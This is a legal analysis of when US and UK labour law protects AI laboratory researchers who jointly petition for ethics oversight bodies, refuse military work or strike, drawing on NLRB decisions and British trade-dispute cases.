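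## Can staff be punished for jointly demanding an ethics oversight body?

A laboratory may break the law by punishing staff who jointly demand an ethics oversight body, even if it has no duty to negotiate over one. In the United States, this depends mainly on what the staff want the body to do. The NLRA probably protects them if the body would affect their own working lives, for example by hearing appeals from researchers who object to a project, but probably not if it would only review products and customers. In Britain, it depends mainly on whether the staff act through a union.

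Section 7 of the NLRA protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", but it does not cover supervisors or managerial employees. If a laboratory dismisses an employee over a joint letter, the NLRB asks whether she acted with or for her colleagues, whether they were pursuing their interests as employees, whether the way she acted forfeits protection, and whether the laboratory dismissed her because of the letter. Most disputes over safety letters are likely to depend on whether the employees were pursuing their interests as employees.

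### Acting together

A letter signed by two employees is concerted activity. In the *Meyers* cases of the 1980s, the NLRB decided that an employee who speaks up alone also acts in concert if she has her colleagues' authority, tries to start group action, or brings a genuine group complaint to management. According to Berger's *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness but Leaves Mutual Aid or Protection*, even a conversation between two people can count.

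In *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), the Board made the test stricter. An employee had remarked in front of co-workers that an arriving customer had tipped badly in the past, and the Board treated this as a personal gripe. It listed five factors that suggest group action, including whether the employer had called a meeting to announce a change in working conditions, whether the speaker protested or only asked a question, and whether she was also complaining for others. In *Miller Plastic* (2023), the Board overruled *Alstate* and went back to weighing all the evidence without a checklist.

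Ronald Vincer, the employee in *Miller Plastic*, made plastic parts in Pennsylvania. At a staff meeting in March 2020, he objected that the company lacked proper Covid-19 precautions and that people shouldn't be working. The company dismissed him eight days later. In *Miller Plastic Products Inc v. National Labor Relations Board*, McKee (2025) wrote for a federal appeals court that Vincer had acted in concert, because he had raised a concern he and his colleagues shared.

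The Board may soon narrow the test again. In August, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) announced that the Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, intends to ask it to revisit *Miller Plastic*. *Appeal Gives Trump NLRB Chance To Mull Group Action Lines* (Campbell, 2026) describes a pending case that would let the Board do so, in which a worker complained to a co-worker about a colleague's pay. By tradition, the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent, and it now has three Republican members.

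The safest course for researchers is to collect a second signature before sending anything and to write about shared concerns. In May 2026 the US National Labor Relations Board rejected the claim of an Apple software developer who had sent mass emails and Slack messages to co-workers about her own disputes with management, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges* (2026).

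### Employees' interests and the public's

The leading case on "mutual aid or protection" is *Eastex* (1978). A Texas paper company had refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter on its property, partly because two of the articles were political. One urged readers to oppose a proposed anti-union provision in the state constitution, and the other criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court ruled for the employees, seven to two, and held that employees may try to improve their position through channels outside the company, including legislatures, and may support the employees of other companies.

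This makes the right to campaign broader than the duty to bargain. An employer doesn't have to bargain with its staff over the national minimum wage, but it may not dismiss them for lobbying to raise it. Researchers who petitioned for better treatment of the contractors who label their data would also have a strong claim to protection. In 2020 Amazon dismissed two technology workers who had publicly supported its warehouse staff. The NLRB's lawyers directed a regional office to issue a complaint, and Amazon settled in September 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* (2021).

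The Court also said in *Eastex* that at some point the link between a campaign and the employees' interests becomes too "attenuated" for the Act to apply. It left the Board to decide when that happens, and the Board has often held that campaigns for the public's welfare, rather than the employees' own, fall outside the Act.

In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline to report excessive heat at the nursing home where they worked. The Board held that the Act did not protect them because they had called about the residents, even though they worked in the same heat. The Board has been more willing to protect nurses who complain about staffing levels, because understaffing increases their own workload as well as the danger to patients. In 2007, for example, it held that Valley Hospital in Las Vegas had unlawfully dismissed a nurse who publicly criticised its staffing.

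In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), the Board applied this distinction to people in the same campaign. School bus drivers in Massachusetts wrote individual letters to local officials, asking them not to give the bus contract to a company that the drivers expected to offer worse terms. The company won the contract and refused to hire drivers who had written. The Board protected those whose letters mainly raised concerns about employment, but not those who had written only about the children's safety.

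Safety testers at an AI laboratory are in a similar position to the nurses. If a company halved the testing time for a new model and its testers wrote a letter saying only that the model could help someone build a weapon, they would risk the result in *Waters*. They would be much safer if they also objected to working through the night, approving tests they had no time to run, and taking the blame if the model later caused harm. These objections would need to be sincere and included in the letter, because the Board looks at the employees' purpose when they acted.

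The most helpful recent decision for engineers is *Snowflake*, which the Board decided unanimously on 16 September 2026. Snowflake, a Californian software company, had begun requiring designated reviewers to approve certain code changes. At a meeting of about 25 staff, an engineer objected that the rule was unclear, that two reviewers might be biased, that engineers could lose bonuses for breaking it by accident, and that approvals would slow everyone down. Snowflake dismissed him about two months later. It argued that the rule was purely a business decision, but the Board found that it affected working conditions and carried an implied threat of penalties, as Duane Morris' *NLRB Affirms in Precedential Decision* explains. The engineer had stopped being a senior director only four days before the meeting, and in that role he would probably have been a supervisor with no claim.

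Staff who criticise a laboratory's procedure for approving model releases can probably claim protection if the procedure affects their workload, evaluations or pay. Staff who criticise only the decision to release a model have a weaker claim.

### The Microsoft protest

The clearest warning for campaigns against military contracts comes from Microsoft. In May 2024 some of its employees launched a petition whose demands included ending the company's cloud-computing contracts with Israel. That autumn two of them organised a vigil and fundraiser for Gaza at its headquarters near Seattle. Microsoft told them to hold it elsewhere, and dismissed them when they went ahead.

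In a memorandum of 10 July 2026, the NLRB's Division of Advice, which guides its regional offices on difficult cases, concluded that the dismissals were lawful. The protest aimed to make Microsoft cut ties with the Israeli government, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and collect money for relief, which the NLRB's lawyers did not consider an attempt to improve working conditions. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026) describes the link to the workplace as too tenuous. The petition had also asked Microsoft to protect employees' freedom of speech, so one demand about working conditions may not be enough to give legal protection to a campaign mainly about a customer.

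The memorandum does not bind the Board, but it still matters because employees can't take an NLRA claim to court themselves, and a case normally ends if the general counsel's office declines to prosecute it.

Decker (2026), in *September 4, 2026*, sees the memorandum as a departure from the Board's *Home Depot* decision of 2024. In that case, an employee at a Minnesota store wrote "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on his apron and resigned when managers told him to remove it. The Board ruled for him because it considered the slogan a logical outgrowth of earlier complaints he and his colleagues had made about racism at the store.

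The two cases are easier to reconcile than Decker suggests, since the Home Depot employees had a grievance about their own workplace. *Home Depot* is also now a weak precedent, because a federal appeals court set aside the Board's order in November 2025. The court held that the company had good enough reasons to ban the slogan, given the tension near the store after the murder of George Floyd, and did not decide whether the Act protected the display.

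The NLRB has since confirmed that an employee's action is not protected merely because it grew out of an earlier group complaint. In April 2026 it upheld the dismissal of an employee of the Korean Resource Center, a community organisation in Los Angeles, who had emailed an outside partner about a mural they were designing together. Nobody disputed that the email grew out of earlier group activity, but the NLRB found that its purpose was not to help employees.

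These views also change with the administration. In March 2021 Peter Ohr, then the acting general counsel, wrote that advocacy could be for mutual aid even when employees had not explicitly connected it to the workplace, according to Law360's *NLRB Memo Signals Expansion Of Workers' Protected Activity*. Researchers may therefore have to defend a letter under a general counsel whose view differs from that of the one in office when they signed it.

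### Three versions of one letter

A group of 40 non-supervisory researchers at a California laboratory might write to their chief executive about an AI system that selects military targets.

If the researchers write only "stop this product", the company can probably dismiss them without breaking the NLRA, because they are objecting to what it sells and to whom, as the Microsoft staff did. The April 2026 letter asking Google to reject all classified work has the same weakness. The researchers could strengthen their position by explaining how the project harms them as employees, for example by exposing them to disturbing footage, but a single sentence added for legal cover might not persuade the Board.

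If staff jointly ask for a right to refuse work, the Act probably protects them, because they are asking to change what work the company can order and what discipline it can impose. Their moral reasons for asking should not matter. The protection covers the request, but not necessarily a refusal to do the work before the company agrees.

"Protect staff who raise risks" is the safest of the three demands because protection from retaliation is clearly a condition of employment, even if the risks staff want to report threaten only the public. A researcher who has seen a colleague lose a promotion after reporting a dangerous test result has an ordinary workplace grievance.

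Whether US law protects a demand for an ethics oversight body may depend on what the body would do. Asking for a panel that can approve or block contracts is close to asking the company to stop a product. If the panel would also hear appeals from staff who object to an assignment and protect them from retaliation, the researchers are asking for a grievance procedure. American researchers should describe the body that way, provided they actually want it to do those things.

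If staff put all these demands in one letter, the Board might decide that the letter is mainly about the product and therefore unprotected. But if it finds that part of the letter is protected, the company will struggle to prove that it punished the signers only for the rest.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of 28 July 2026, is harder to classify. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately pace automated AI development. Under *Eastex*, it doesn't matter that they wrote to the government instead of their employers. The problem is the letter's subject, because a request to slow a dangerous technology resembles the nurses' call about the residents. A signer could argue that automated AI research threatens researchers' jobs, much as a minimum wage affects workers' pay. This is plausible,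 but she would need evidence that the signers had their jobs in mind. An employee in California might do better under state law on political activity.

### Disloyal or abusive conduct

Employees can lose the Act's protection because of how they campaign. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians at a North Carolina television station were in a contract dispute. Some of them distributed leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty.

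The Board and courts have read this case to mean that employees may criticise their employer to outsiders if they make clear that they are in a dispute with it, and if their criticism is not so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue that it loses protection. Judges disagree about how much disloyalty is too much. In *MikLin* (2017), workers at a chain of Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. The Board ruled that the posters were protected, but a federal appeals court held that the workers had attacked the product so harshly that their employer could dismiss them, even though the posters mentioned sick leave.

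An open letter to customers warning that a laboratory's model is unsafe would carry the same risk. Researchers would be safer addressing the letter to management, checking each factual claim, and stating which workplace demand the criticism supports. Publishing confidential test results or contract terms would give the company a separate reason to dismiss them.

The rules on abusive conduct became stricter on 23 September 2026, when the Board decided *Lion Elastomers III*. For decades the Board had used special tests for employees who swore at or insulted managers during protected activity, with factors such as where the outburst happened, what it was about and whether the employer had provoked it. The Board dropped those tests in 2020, restored them in 2023, and has now dropped them again.

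The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) now asks whether the employer would have punished the same conduct if the employee had not been engaged in protected activity. A company may discipline a researcher who swears at a vice president while presenting a petition if it normally disciplines people for swearing at managers. If it tolerates the same language in arguments about product launches, the punishment will be hard to defend. According to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*, the Board relied mostly on procedural grounds when it returned to this standard, and Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* notes that this leaves some doubt about the Board's own view of the issue.

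LeClercq (2025) criticises the longer trend in *Labor Strife and Peace*, arguing that Congress meant to protect angry confrontation at work as a step towards organising, and that employers can now dismiss people without a union for incivility almost with impunity. She is arguing for what the law might become, so a researcher who wants to keep her job is safer writing politely.

### The employer's reason

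An employer rarely admits that it dismissed someone over a petition. Since *Wright Line* (1980), the general counsel has had to prove that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that the activity was a motivating factor in the punishment. The employer can then avoid liability by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

Snowflake failed to prove this. It had criticised the engineer's performance before the meeting but decided to dismiss him only afterwards, and its human resources department cited his comments as a reason in a memo. A software company also lost part of an appeal in May 2026 after dismissing an employee who had created and shared a salary spreadsheet. The court rejected the company's explanations because they kept changing, according to the NLRB's summary (2026).

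In March 2026 the Board accepted that a New York hospital would have dismissed a radiology technician whether or not she had supported a union, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026). In Vincer's case, the appeals court agreed that his protest was one motive for his dismissal, but sent the case back because the Board had not properly considered the company's evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. He had a record of talking and using his phone at work, and the company was cutting costs.

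AI researchers are vulnerable here because much of their work is hard to measure. A laboratory that wanted to dismiss a signer could point to a failed project or a change in research priorities. Good performance reviews from before the letter would help her, as would evidence that colleagues with similar results kept their jobs or that the laboratory treated signers differently from people who hadn't signed.

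### The Google dismissals

In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had been active in internal protests, and a fifth the following month. It accused the four of searching for and sharing internal information that they did not need for their work. All five filed charges with the NLRB.

In December 2020 the agency issued a complaint over two of them. Laurence Berland had opposed Google's hiring of IRI Consultants, a firm known for advising companies on resisting unions. Kathryn Spiers had written a browser notification that told colleagues about their right to organise when they visited IRI's website. The agency initially dropped the claims of the other three, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, who had campaigned against working with the US border agency.

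This was the same distinction between working conditions and customers that later decided the Microsoft case. But in 2021, after President Biden took office, Ohr revived the three claims. Google settled privately in 2022, after a hearing but before the judge ruled, so nobody knows whether the Board would have protected employees who opposed a government contract on moral grounds.

In April 2024, Google employees protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. They staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees and then about 20 more, some of whom said they had not taken part.

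The dismissed staff filed a charge with the NLRB, describing the protest as peaceful and directly connected to their terms of work. Google said that they had disrupted its offices and prevented colleagues from working. No ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Under the reasoning in the Microsoft memorandum, those who joined the sit-ins are unlikely to succeed. Employees who occupy an executive's office can lose protection even when they are protesting about pay. Those who only signed a letter or watched the protest could defend their conduct more easily, but they would still have to connect Nimbus to their interests as employees.

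### British law protects union activity

British law gives workers no general right to act together. Section 146 of TULRCA bars an employer from subjecting a worker to a detriment for the sole or main purpose of deterring or penalising union membership, or participation in the activities of an independent union "at an appropriate time". Section 152 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee mainly for the same reasons, regardless of length of service. An appropriate time means outside working hours, including breaks, or during working hours if the employer has agreed.

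These sections don't require the activity to concern pay or conditions. If the CWU's DeepMind members voted to publish a letter against military contracts and collected signatures at lunchtime, they would probably be taking part in union activities. No court or tribunal appears to have decided whether a purely political letter qualifies, and Google could argue that it fell outside a union's proper functions. The researchers would still have a stronger claim in London than their colleagues in California.

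Staff would lose that advantage by acting outside the union. In *Chant v Aquaboats* (1978), a union member working for a boatbuilder organised a petition about an unsafe machine, and a union official looked it over before he submitted it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was not a union activity, because employees do not act for their union just by being members. An informal letter like the one from DeepMind staff in May 2024 would probably not count as a union activity for the same reason, however many signers were in the CWU. The union's branch should adopt a letter, issue it in the union's name and record its decision.

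A group that researchers set up themselves might not count either. In law, a union must be independent of the employer, and its principal purposes must include regulating relations between workers and employers. An association that campaigned only for safer AI would not meet that definition.

UK employees who sign a letter outside a union are still protected against unfair dismissal once they have served long enough. A tribunal would ask whether dismissal was a reasonable response, and for a polite internal letter it often would not be. But this protection does not cover milder punishment. If Google gave a signer a smaller grant of shares, and her contract left the amount to Google's discretion, she might have no claim. The laws on whistleblowing and belief discrimination could help some signers, but neither protects them for having acted together.

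British law is fairly tolerant of harsh words in union activity. In *Bass Taverns v Burgess* (1995), a pub manager who was also a union representative told trainees at a recruitment talk that the company cared only about profit. The company removed him from his training role, and he resigned. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because employers must expect criticism at a union recruitment meeting. A union member can still lose protection for conduct that is wholly unreasonable, unrelated to the union's work or malicious. DeepMind researchers who leaked a model's weights to embarrass Google would clearly lose protection.

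The employer's motive matters in Britain too. In a detriment case, the employer has to show the main purpose of its action, which helps workers because they cannot see how the company made its decision. But a claim can fail if the employer had mixed motives. If Google proved that it had denied a researcher promotion mainly because of weak results, she would lose even if managers also disliked her union work.

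### Non-disparagement clauses

DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparaging the company covers any negative opinion. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier laboratory with such a restrictive non-disparagement clause. OpenAI used lifelong clauses in its exit agreements until May 2024, when journalists revealed that departing staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from the clauses.

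The clause gives DeepMind's London staff a further reason to campaign through the union. If an employee criticises the company in an ordinary open letter, Google can cite breach of contract when it disciplines her. If she does so as part of the CWU's activities, section 288 of TULRCA helps her, because it voids any agreement that tries to exclude or limit the rights in the Act. Google could not use the clause to escape sections 146 and 152, although it might still argue that she had lost their protection by acting maliciously.

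People who have already left are more exposed, since they no longer have a job for those sections to protect. Google could ask a court to stop a former researcher from repeating her criticism, or sue her for damages, but it would have difficulty with both. Before a trial, a court may not normally block publication unless the company is likely to win, and it must give particular weight to freedom of expression. To recover substantial damages, Google would have to show that the criticism had caused a financial loss. It also cannot use the clause to stop legally protected whistleblowing. The clause probably works mainly by frightening people who do not know this or cannot afford a lawyer.

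If DeepMind amends the clause, current and former staff should ask for a signed deed releasing them from it, because under English law a simple promise not to enforce it may not be fully binding if they give nothing in return.

American law is more favourable to employees on this point, for now. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the NLRB held that an employer may not even offer a severance agreement that requires employees to give up their section 7 rights through broad confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. *Stericycle*, decided the same year, applies a similar approach to rules for current staff. *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026) explains that the Board presumes a rule is unlawful if it has a reasonable tendency to discourage protected activity, unless the employer proves that a narrower rule would not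 serve its legitimate interests. A Californian laboratory's lifelong ban on expressing negative opinions would almost certainly fail that test.

Carey is asking the Board to overrule both decisions, so they may not protect American researchers for long. They also protect only speech that section 7 covers, so a company could still try to enforce a narrower clause against an employee who attacked its products for reasons unrelated to work. California limits such clauses further, but its Silenced No More Act of 2021 mainly protects people who disclose unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment and discrimination. An employee who objects to a lawful weapons contract would need some other protection.

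## When may researchers in the UK strike or refuse part of their work?

Researchers in Britain can strike, or refuse part of their work, with legal protection if their union calls the action, the action concerns a trade dispute with their own employer, union members have voted for it, and the employer has had ten days' notice. The employer doesn't have to recognise the union, so the CWU could call a strike at DeepMind while the CAC is still considering its application, or even after losing the recognition ballot. The trade dispute condition would be the hardest for the CWU to meet, because the term covers disagreements about people's jobs but generally not about an employer's customers.

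### The ballot and the notice

A union must tell the employer about a strike ballot at least seven days before voting opens. According to Thompsons' *Industrial Action*, this notice now has to list only the categories of workers, the workplaces involved and the total number of workers. Google would therefore learn from it roughly how many of its London researchers might strike, but not their names.

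To be able to call both a strike and action short of a strike, the union must ask about each in a separate question on the voting paper, and each needs its own majority. Suppose the CWU sends papers to 500 members at DeepMind and 300 vote. If they reject a strike by 160 to 140 but support action short of a strike by 230 to 70, the CWU may organise a research strike but not a walkout.

It isn't always clear whether a plan involves a strike or action short of a strike. In *Connex* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that rail workers who refused overtime and rest-day shifts were on strike, because they had agreed to stop work together at certain times. Parliament then classified overtime bans as action short of a strike. If a researcher who spends all her time training Gemini refused to do that work, she would have little left to do, and a judge might decide that she was on strike. The CWU could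 avoid the problem by asking about both kinds of action on the ballot and winning both votes.

At least half of the members entitled to vote in a strike ballot must also do so. Section 68 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* would abolish this threshold, but ministers have not brought it into force. They were expected to do so in August 2026, but CMS's *Employment Rights Act tracker* (2026) still listed no date on 25 November. *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule* (Mahmood, 2026) reported on 4 December that the leaders of Unite and Unison had asked the business secretary to drop the rule. The government replied that it would first assess how new voting methods affect turnout. Ballots still fail because of the rule, including one at the Department for Education in July (Civil Service World, *DfE strike ballot fails to hit 50% turnout threshold*, 2026).

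In the example above, 300 votes out of 500 would be enough. If only 240 members had voted, the ballot would have failed even if all 240 wanted to act. A recognition ballot has no minimum turnout, but everyone in the bargaining unit can vote, including people with no interest in the union. In a strike ballot, the union ballots only the members it expects to call out, who are more likely to vote.

According to Acas, union members have been able to vote on strikes electronically or at work since 25 August, but only if the employer and the union agree. Without Google's agreement, DeepMind staff would have to vote by post. The CWU and Unite would also each need a valid ballot of their own members. If the CWU reached 60% turnout and Unite only 45%, Unite could not call its members out on strike.

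After a successful ballot, the union must give the employer ten days' notice of the action (14 days before February 2026). The union must also give seven days' notice of the ballot, and a postal vote takes about two weeks, so the whole process takes at least a month. Researchers who learn on Monday that their company will release a model on Friday therefore cannot organise a protected strike in time.

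The ballot now authorises action for 12 months, twice as long as before. The union can suspend the action and start again after giving fresh notice. DeepMind staff could therefore win a ballot, negotiate for several months and still act, provided the dispute remained the same.

Small mistakes don't necessarily invalidate a ballot. In *P v NASUWT* (2003), a teachers' union had accidentally left two members out of a vote that went 26 to none in favour of action. The House of Lords held that the union kept its immunity. A union may also call out members who joined after the ballot, so a researcher who joins the CWU after the vote can still take part.

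### Disputes about jobs and disputes about policy

Section 244 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed subjects, including terms and conditions, hiring and dismissal, the allocation of work, discipline, and machinery for negotiation or consultation about any of them. The list is much longer than "pay, hours and holidays", so researchers can strike over matters that Google would have no duty to discuss under compulsory recognition. They can also strike for recognition.

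The most useful precedent for AI researchers is a 1977 Court of Appeal ruling involving the BBC. The BBC planned to transmit the FA Cup final through a satellite that would let viewers in South Africa watch it, and a broadcasting union opposed to apartheid threatened that its members would refuse to transmit the signal. The court ruled for the BBC because the union was trying to stop a broadcast and had not asked for any change to its members' jobs.

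In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, however, Lord Denning said the union could have asked the BBC for a contract clause excusing members from working on broadcasts to South Africa, because they found such broadcasts obnoxious. If the BBC had refused the clause, or refused to negotiate about it, that might have been a trade dispute.

Lord Denning's clause is very close to the moral refusal clause that DeepMind staff want. His remark did not decide the case, so it does not bind later courts, but the House of Lords approved it in *Hadmor* (1982).

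The House of Lords took a stricter view of contract clauses in *Universe Tankships*. The International Transport Workers' Federation had blocked a tanker in Milford Haven until its owners met several demands, including a payment to the federation's welfare fund. By three votes to two, the judges held that the owners could recover that payment, because the demand for it did not concern the crew's terms of employment. Lord Cross added that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by insisting that the employer write the demand into its workers' contracts.

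These two views are compatible if the important question is whether the clause changes the researcher's own duties. A clause that lets her decline to build targeting software does, as Lord Denning's clause would have changed the broadcasters' duties. A clause in her contract that stops Google from selling Gemini to the Pentagon controls the company's sales without changing her duties, so Lord Cross's objection applies to it much more strongly.

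Both cases arose under an older law that required only that the dispute be connected with employment. The Employment Act 1982 introduced the words "wholly or mainly", and a union soon lost a case because of them. The Post Office Engineering Union, a forerunner of the CWU, had told its members not to connect Mercury, a new private telephone company, to British Telecom's network. The union said that competition threatened its members' jobs.

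According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the Court of Appeal in *Mercury v Scott-Garner* (1983) concluded from the union's letters and other documents that the union probably couldn't show that the dispute came from fear of redundancy rather than political objections to government policy. The union had a job security agreement with British Telecom but had not relied on it in the dispute, which weakened its argument about jobs.

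Teachers had more success in 1993, when the NASUWT union told its members to boycott tests under the new national curriculum. Wandsworth council argued that the union was really fighting the government's education policy. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Wandsworth v NASUWT* because, although many teachers did dislike the policy, the union's letters and ballot question had concentrated on the extra work the tests caused.

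*P v NASUWT* is even more useful to researchers, because it concerned a refusal to do one task. After a pupil excluded for disruptive behaviour won his place back on appeal, the union's members refused to teach him. The pupil sued the union, arguing that a trade dispute had to be about the general rules of employment, such as whether teachers must follow the head teacher's directions, and not about a single direction. The House of Lords rejected this argument. According to Thompsons' *P v NASUWT*, Lord Hoffmann held that "a dispute about what the workers are obliged to do" concerns terms and conditions.

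The school could still educate the pupil, and supply teachers taught him separately, according to Thompsons' *P v NASUWT (Court of Appeal, 9 May 2001)*. So the dispute was about whether these teachers had to teach him. A group of engineers who refused to adapt Gemini for a military customer, but accepted that Google could ask someone else, could likewise argue that their dispute was about whether they had to do the work.

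The comparison is imperfect because the teachers objected to conditions in their own classrooms, while the engineers would object to what a customer might do with their work. Since the 1982 change, no British court appears to have decided whether a dispute over a purely moral refusal is a trade dispute.

### Testing the DeepMind demands

The moral refusal clause is the demand most likely to support a strike, because it concerns researchers' duties, the allocation of work and discipline, all of which section 244 lists. Google could argue that the clause was a pretext for stopping its military contracts, and that the dispute was therefore mainly political.

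A judge could test that reply by asking what would end the strike. If the researchers would return to work once Google granted the clause, even if it kept the Pentagon as a customer, the dispute would be mainly about their duties. It would be mainly about the contract if they would keep striking until Google cancelled it.

Steinhorn reports that the organisers want to be able to withdraw their own work, which supports the first interpretation. But if a union official told a newspaper that the clause would make the Pentagon deal unworkable, that would help Google's lawyers argue against that interpretation.

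Section 244 describes machinery for negotiation or consultation in almost the same words as section 178, so a demand for an ethics oversight body could be grounds for a strike if the body would mainly hear appeals from staff who had refused work, but probably not if it would approve customers. If the demand combined both functions, the union would have to show that hearing appeals was the main one.

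A strike to make Google end its contracts with Israel and the US military, or restore its old promise not to build weapons, would very probably fall outside section 244. BBC staff who similarly objected to who would receive the BBC's broadcasts lost in 1977, when the definition of a trade dispute was broader. Researchers could say that military work harms their morale or careers, but that harm would have to be the main subject of the dispute, not a consequence of it.

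Putting all the demands into one strike ballot would be a mistake, because a court would look at the whole dispute, and the campaign against military contracts would probably dominate it. The CWU would do better to write to Google asking only for the moral refusal clause and, if Google rejects it, ballot members on that rejection. Researchers could still campaign against the contracts by other means.

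Safety staff may have an easier case. Suppose a company halves the time allowed for testing a new model, so its testers have to work weekends and approve results they have not checked. A strike over staffing and deadlines would resemble the teachers' boycott of the tests, even if many testers were also worried about public safety. A strike that demanded only a delay to the release would look more like the action against Mercury.

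Staff could also strike over plans to replace them with AI agents, since redundancies are on the list of matters a trade dispute can cover. But a demand that the company slow down AI development for the sake of humanity would not become a trade dispute merely because employees made it.

Google would probably test these arguments before any strike began by asking a court for an urgent order against the union. The judge would have to rely mainly on letters, ballot papers and public statements, as in *Mercury*, so the union would need to consider section 244 from its first letter onwards.

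### Decisions taken in California

Google agreed the Pentagon deal in the United States. Section 244(3) allows a trade dispute to concern events abroad, but only if the people striking in Britain are likely to be affected by the outcome in one of the listed ways. Google's London staff would meet this test if the company introduced a worldwide rule that researchers could not decline military projects, but probably not if they struck in sympathy with protesters it had dismissed in California.

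The dispute must also be with the strikers' own employer. DeepMind's management might argue that Alphabet made the decision and that DeepMind had nothing to negotiate. That argument would be weak if London managers were telling London researchers to do the work, because the researchers would then disagree with their employer about their own duties. It would be stronger if a team in California did all the military work and the London researchers only objected to the deal.

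A demand about another company's staff is harder to defend. In a 1998 case that Old Square Chambers summarises, a hospital planned to transfer some services to a private consortium. Its staff wanted the hospital to make the new employers preserve existing employment terms for 30 years, including for people not yet hired. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute, because it concerned terms between workers and a different, future employer. DeepMind staff would face the same difficulty if they struck to make Google impose labour standards on an outside data-labelling company.

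Section 224 of TULRCA also withdraws the union's immunity for secondary action, which means calling for industrial action by workers whose employer is not a party to the dispute. The CWU represents many BT engineers, but it couldn't ask them to support DeepMind's researchers by refusing to maintain Google's connections.

Companies in the same group count as separate employers. In *Dimbleby v NUJ* (1984), the journalists' union was in dispute with a Nottingham newspaper publisher and told journalists at another newspaper company not to supply articles to a printing firm in the publisher's group. The House of Lords held that the printing firm was not a party to the dispute, although the same people controlled both the firm and the publisher. The CWU would therefore have to check which company is named in each researcher's contract. If DeepMind's own company employed some researchers and Google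 UK employed others, the union would need a dispute with each company before it could call on both sets of researchers to take action.

In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case brought by the rail union RMT, that the British ban on secondary action did not breach the right to freedom of association. Researchers who want to strike alongside colleagues at Anthropic or OpenAI would need a separate trade dispute at each company.

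### Dismissal and milder punishment

Section 238A of TULRCA protects employees against dismissal for lawful industrial action, including both strikes and action short of a strike. Until February 2026, this protection generally lasted for only the first 12 weeks of a dispute, after which an employer that had taken reasonable steps to settle could often dismiss people taking action. Parliament has removed that limit, which matters for a research strike because people could continue one for months, since they would still be working.

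The *Mercer* case exposed a gap in the law, which did not protect strikers from punishment short of dismissal. Fiona Mercer, a care worker and union representative, helped to organise strikes in 2019 and spoke to the press about them. Her employer suspended her, which stopped her from earning overtime, and gave her a warning. The Supreme Court left it to Parliament to close the gap.

Parliament added section 236A, which forbids an employer to subject a worker to a detriment for the "sole or main purpose" of deterring, preventing or punishing protected industrial action. Ministers had to define "detriment" in regulations. They considered a fixed list but chose to include every kind of detriment. The government accepted in *Make Work Pay* (Department for Business and Trade, 2026) that employers could evade a list by inventing punishments that weren't on it. The Protection Against Detriment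 (Industrial Action) Regulations 2026 came into force on 30 October, according to Parliament's record.

The section covers threats and penalties before the action begins and punishment afterwards. As under section 146, the employer must prove what its purpose was.

Writing on the UK Labour Law Blog, Ioannis Katsaroumpas, an employment law academic at the University of Sussex, welcomed the ban but argued that the "sole or main purpose" test will let too many employers escape. In his example, an employer selects workers for training by giving equal weight to disciplinary record, complaints, sales and days on strike. Striking counts against a worker, but because it is only one of four equal factors, the employer can say that punishing her for it was not its main purpose.

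He adds that the test would probably not cover an employer that had long tolerated a worker's lateness and disciplined her for it only when she went on strike. She would not have been disciplined without the strike, but the lateness could still be the main reason.

The problem would be serious at an AI laboratory, where promotion depends on judgements about research quality and teamwork. If a Google panel marked a researcher down a little for joining a strike and a little more for weak results, she might lose her claim even though she would have been promoted if she had not joined the strike. Katsaroumpas would prefer the test in discrimination law, which requires only that the forbidden reason significantly influenced the decision.

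In response to fears of speculative claims, the government said that employers already apply the same test to punishment for union activities. This is a reasonable argument that employers know the test, but it does not address the objection that the test may be too weak.

The section also leaves room for employers to punish misconduct during a strike. Chambers and Partners' *Consultation launched on protection from detriments for taking industrial action* mentions a government example of a worker who breaches confidentiality during industrial action. Google would probably rely on that example against DeepMind strikers who gave a journalist details of a classified contract. It's less clear what would happen to a striker who only criticised the company in an interview. Mercer's case did not settle this, because the courts decided the legal question on assumed facts.

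Disputes could also arise over who gets scarce resources. Ashwood and Rosney (2026), in *ERA 2025*, ask whether an employer clearing a backlog after a strike may offer overtime first to people who kept working. A laboratory might give those people priority for computing time. If Google gave a large training run to a team that had not joined the strike, it could say it chose that team because it was ready to start. The strikers would want to know whether Google had allocated computing power that way before.

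### Pay during a research strike

An employer need not pay people for the time they spend on strike. Staff with an annual salary will often lose 1/365 of it for each day on strike, following a 2017 Supreme Court decision about sixth-form college teachers. A researcher who earns £146,000 would lose £400 a day.

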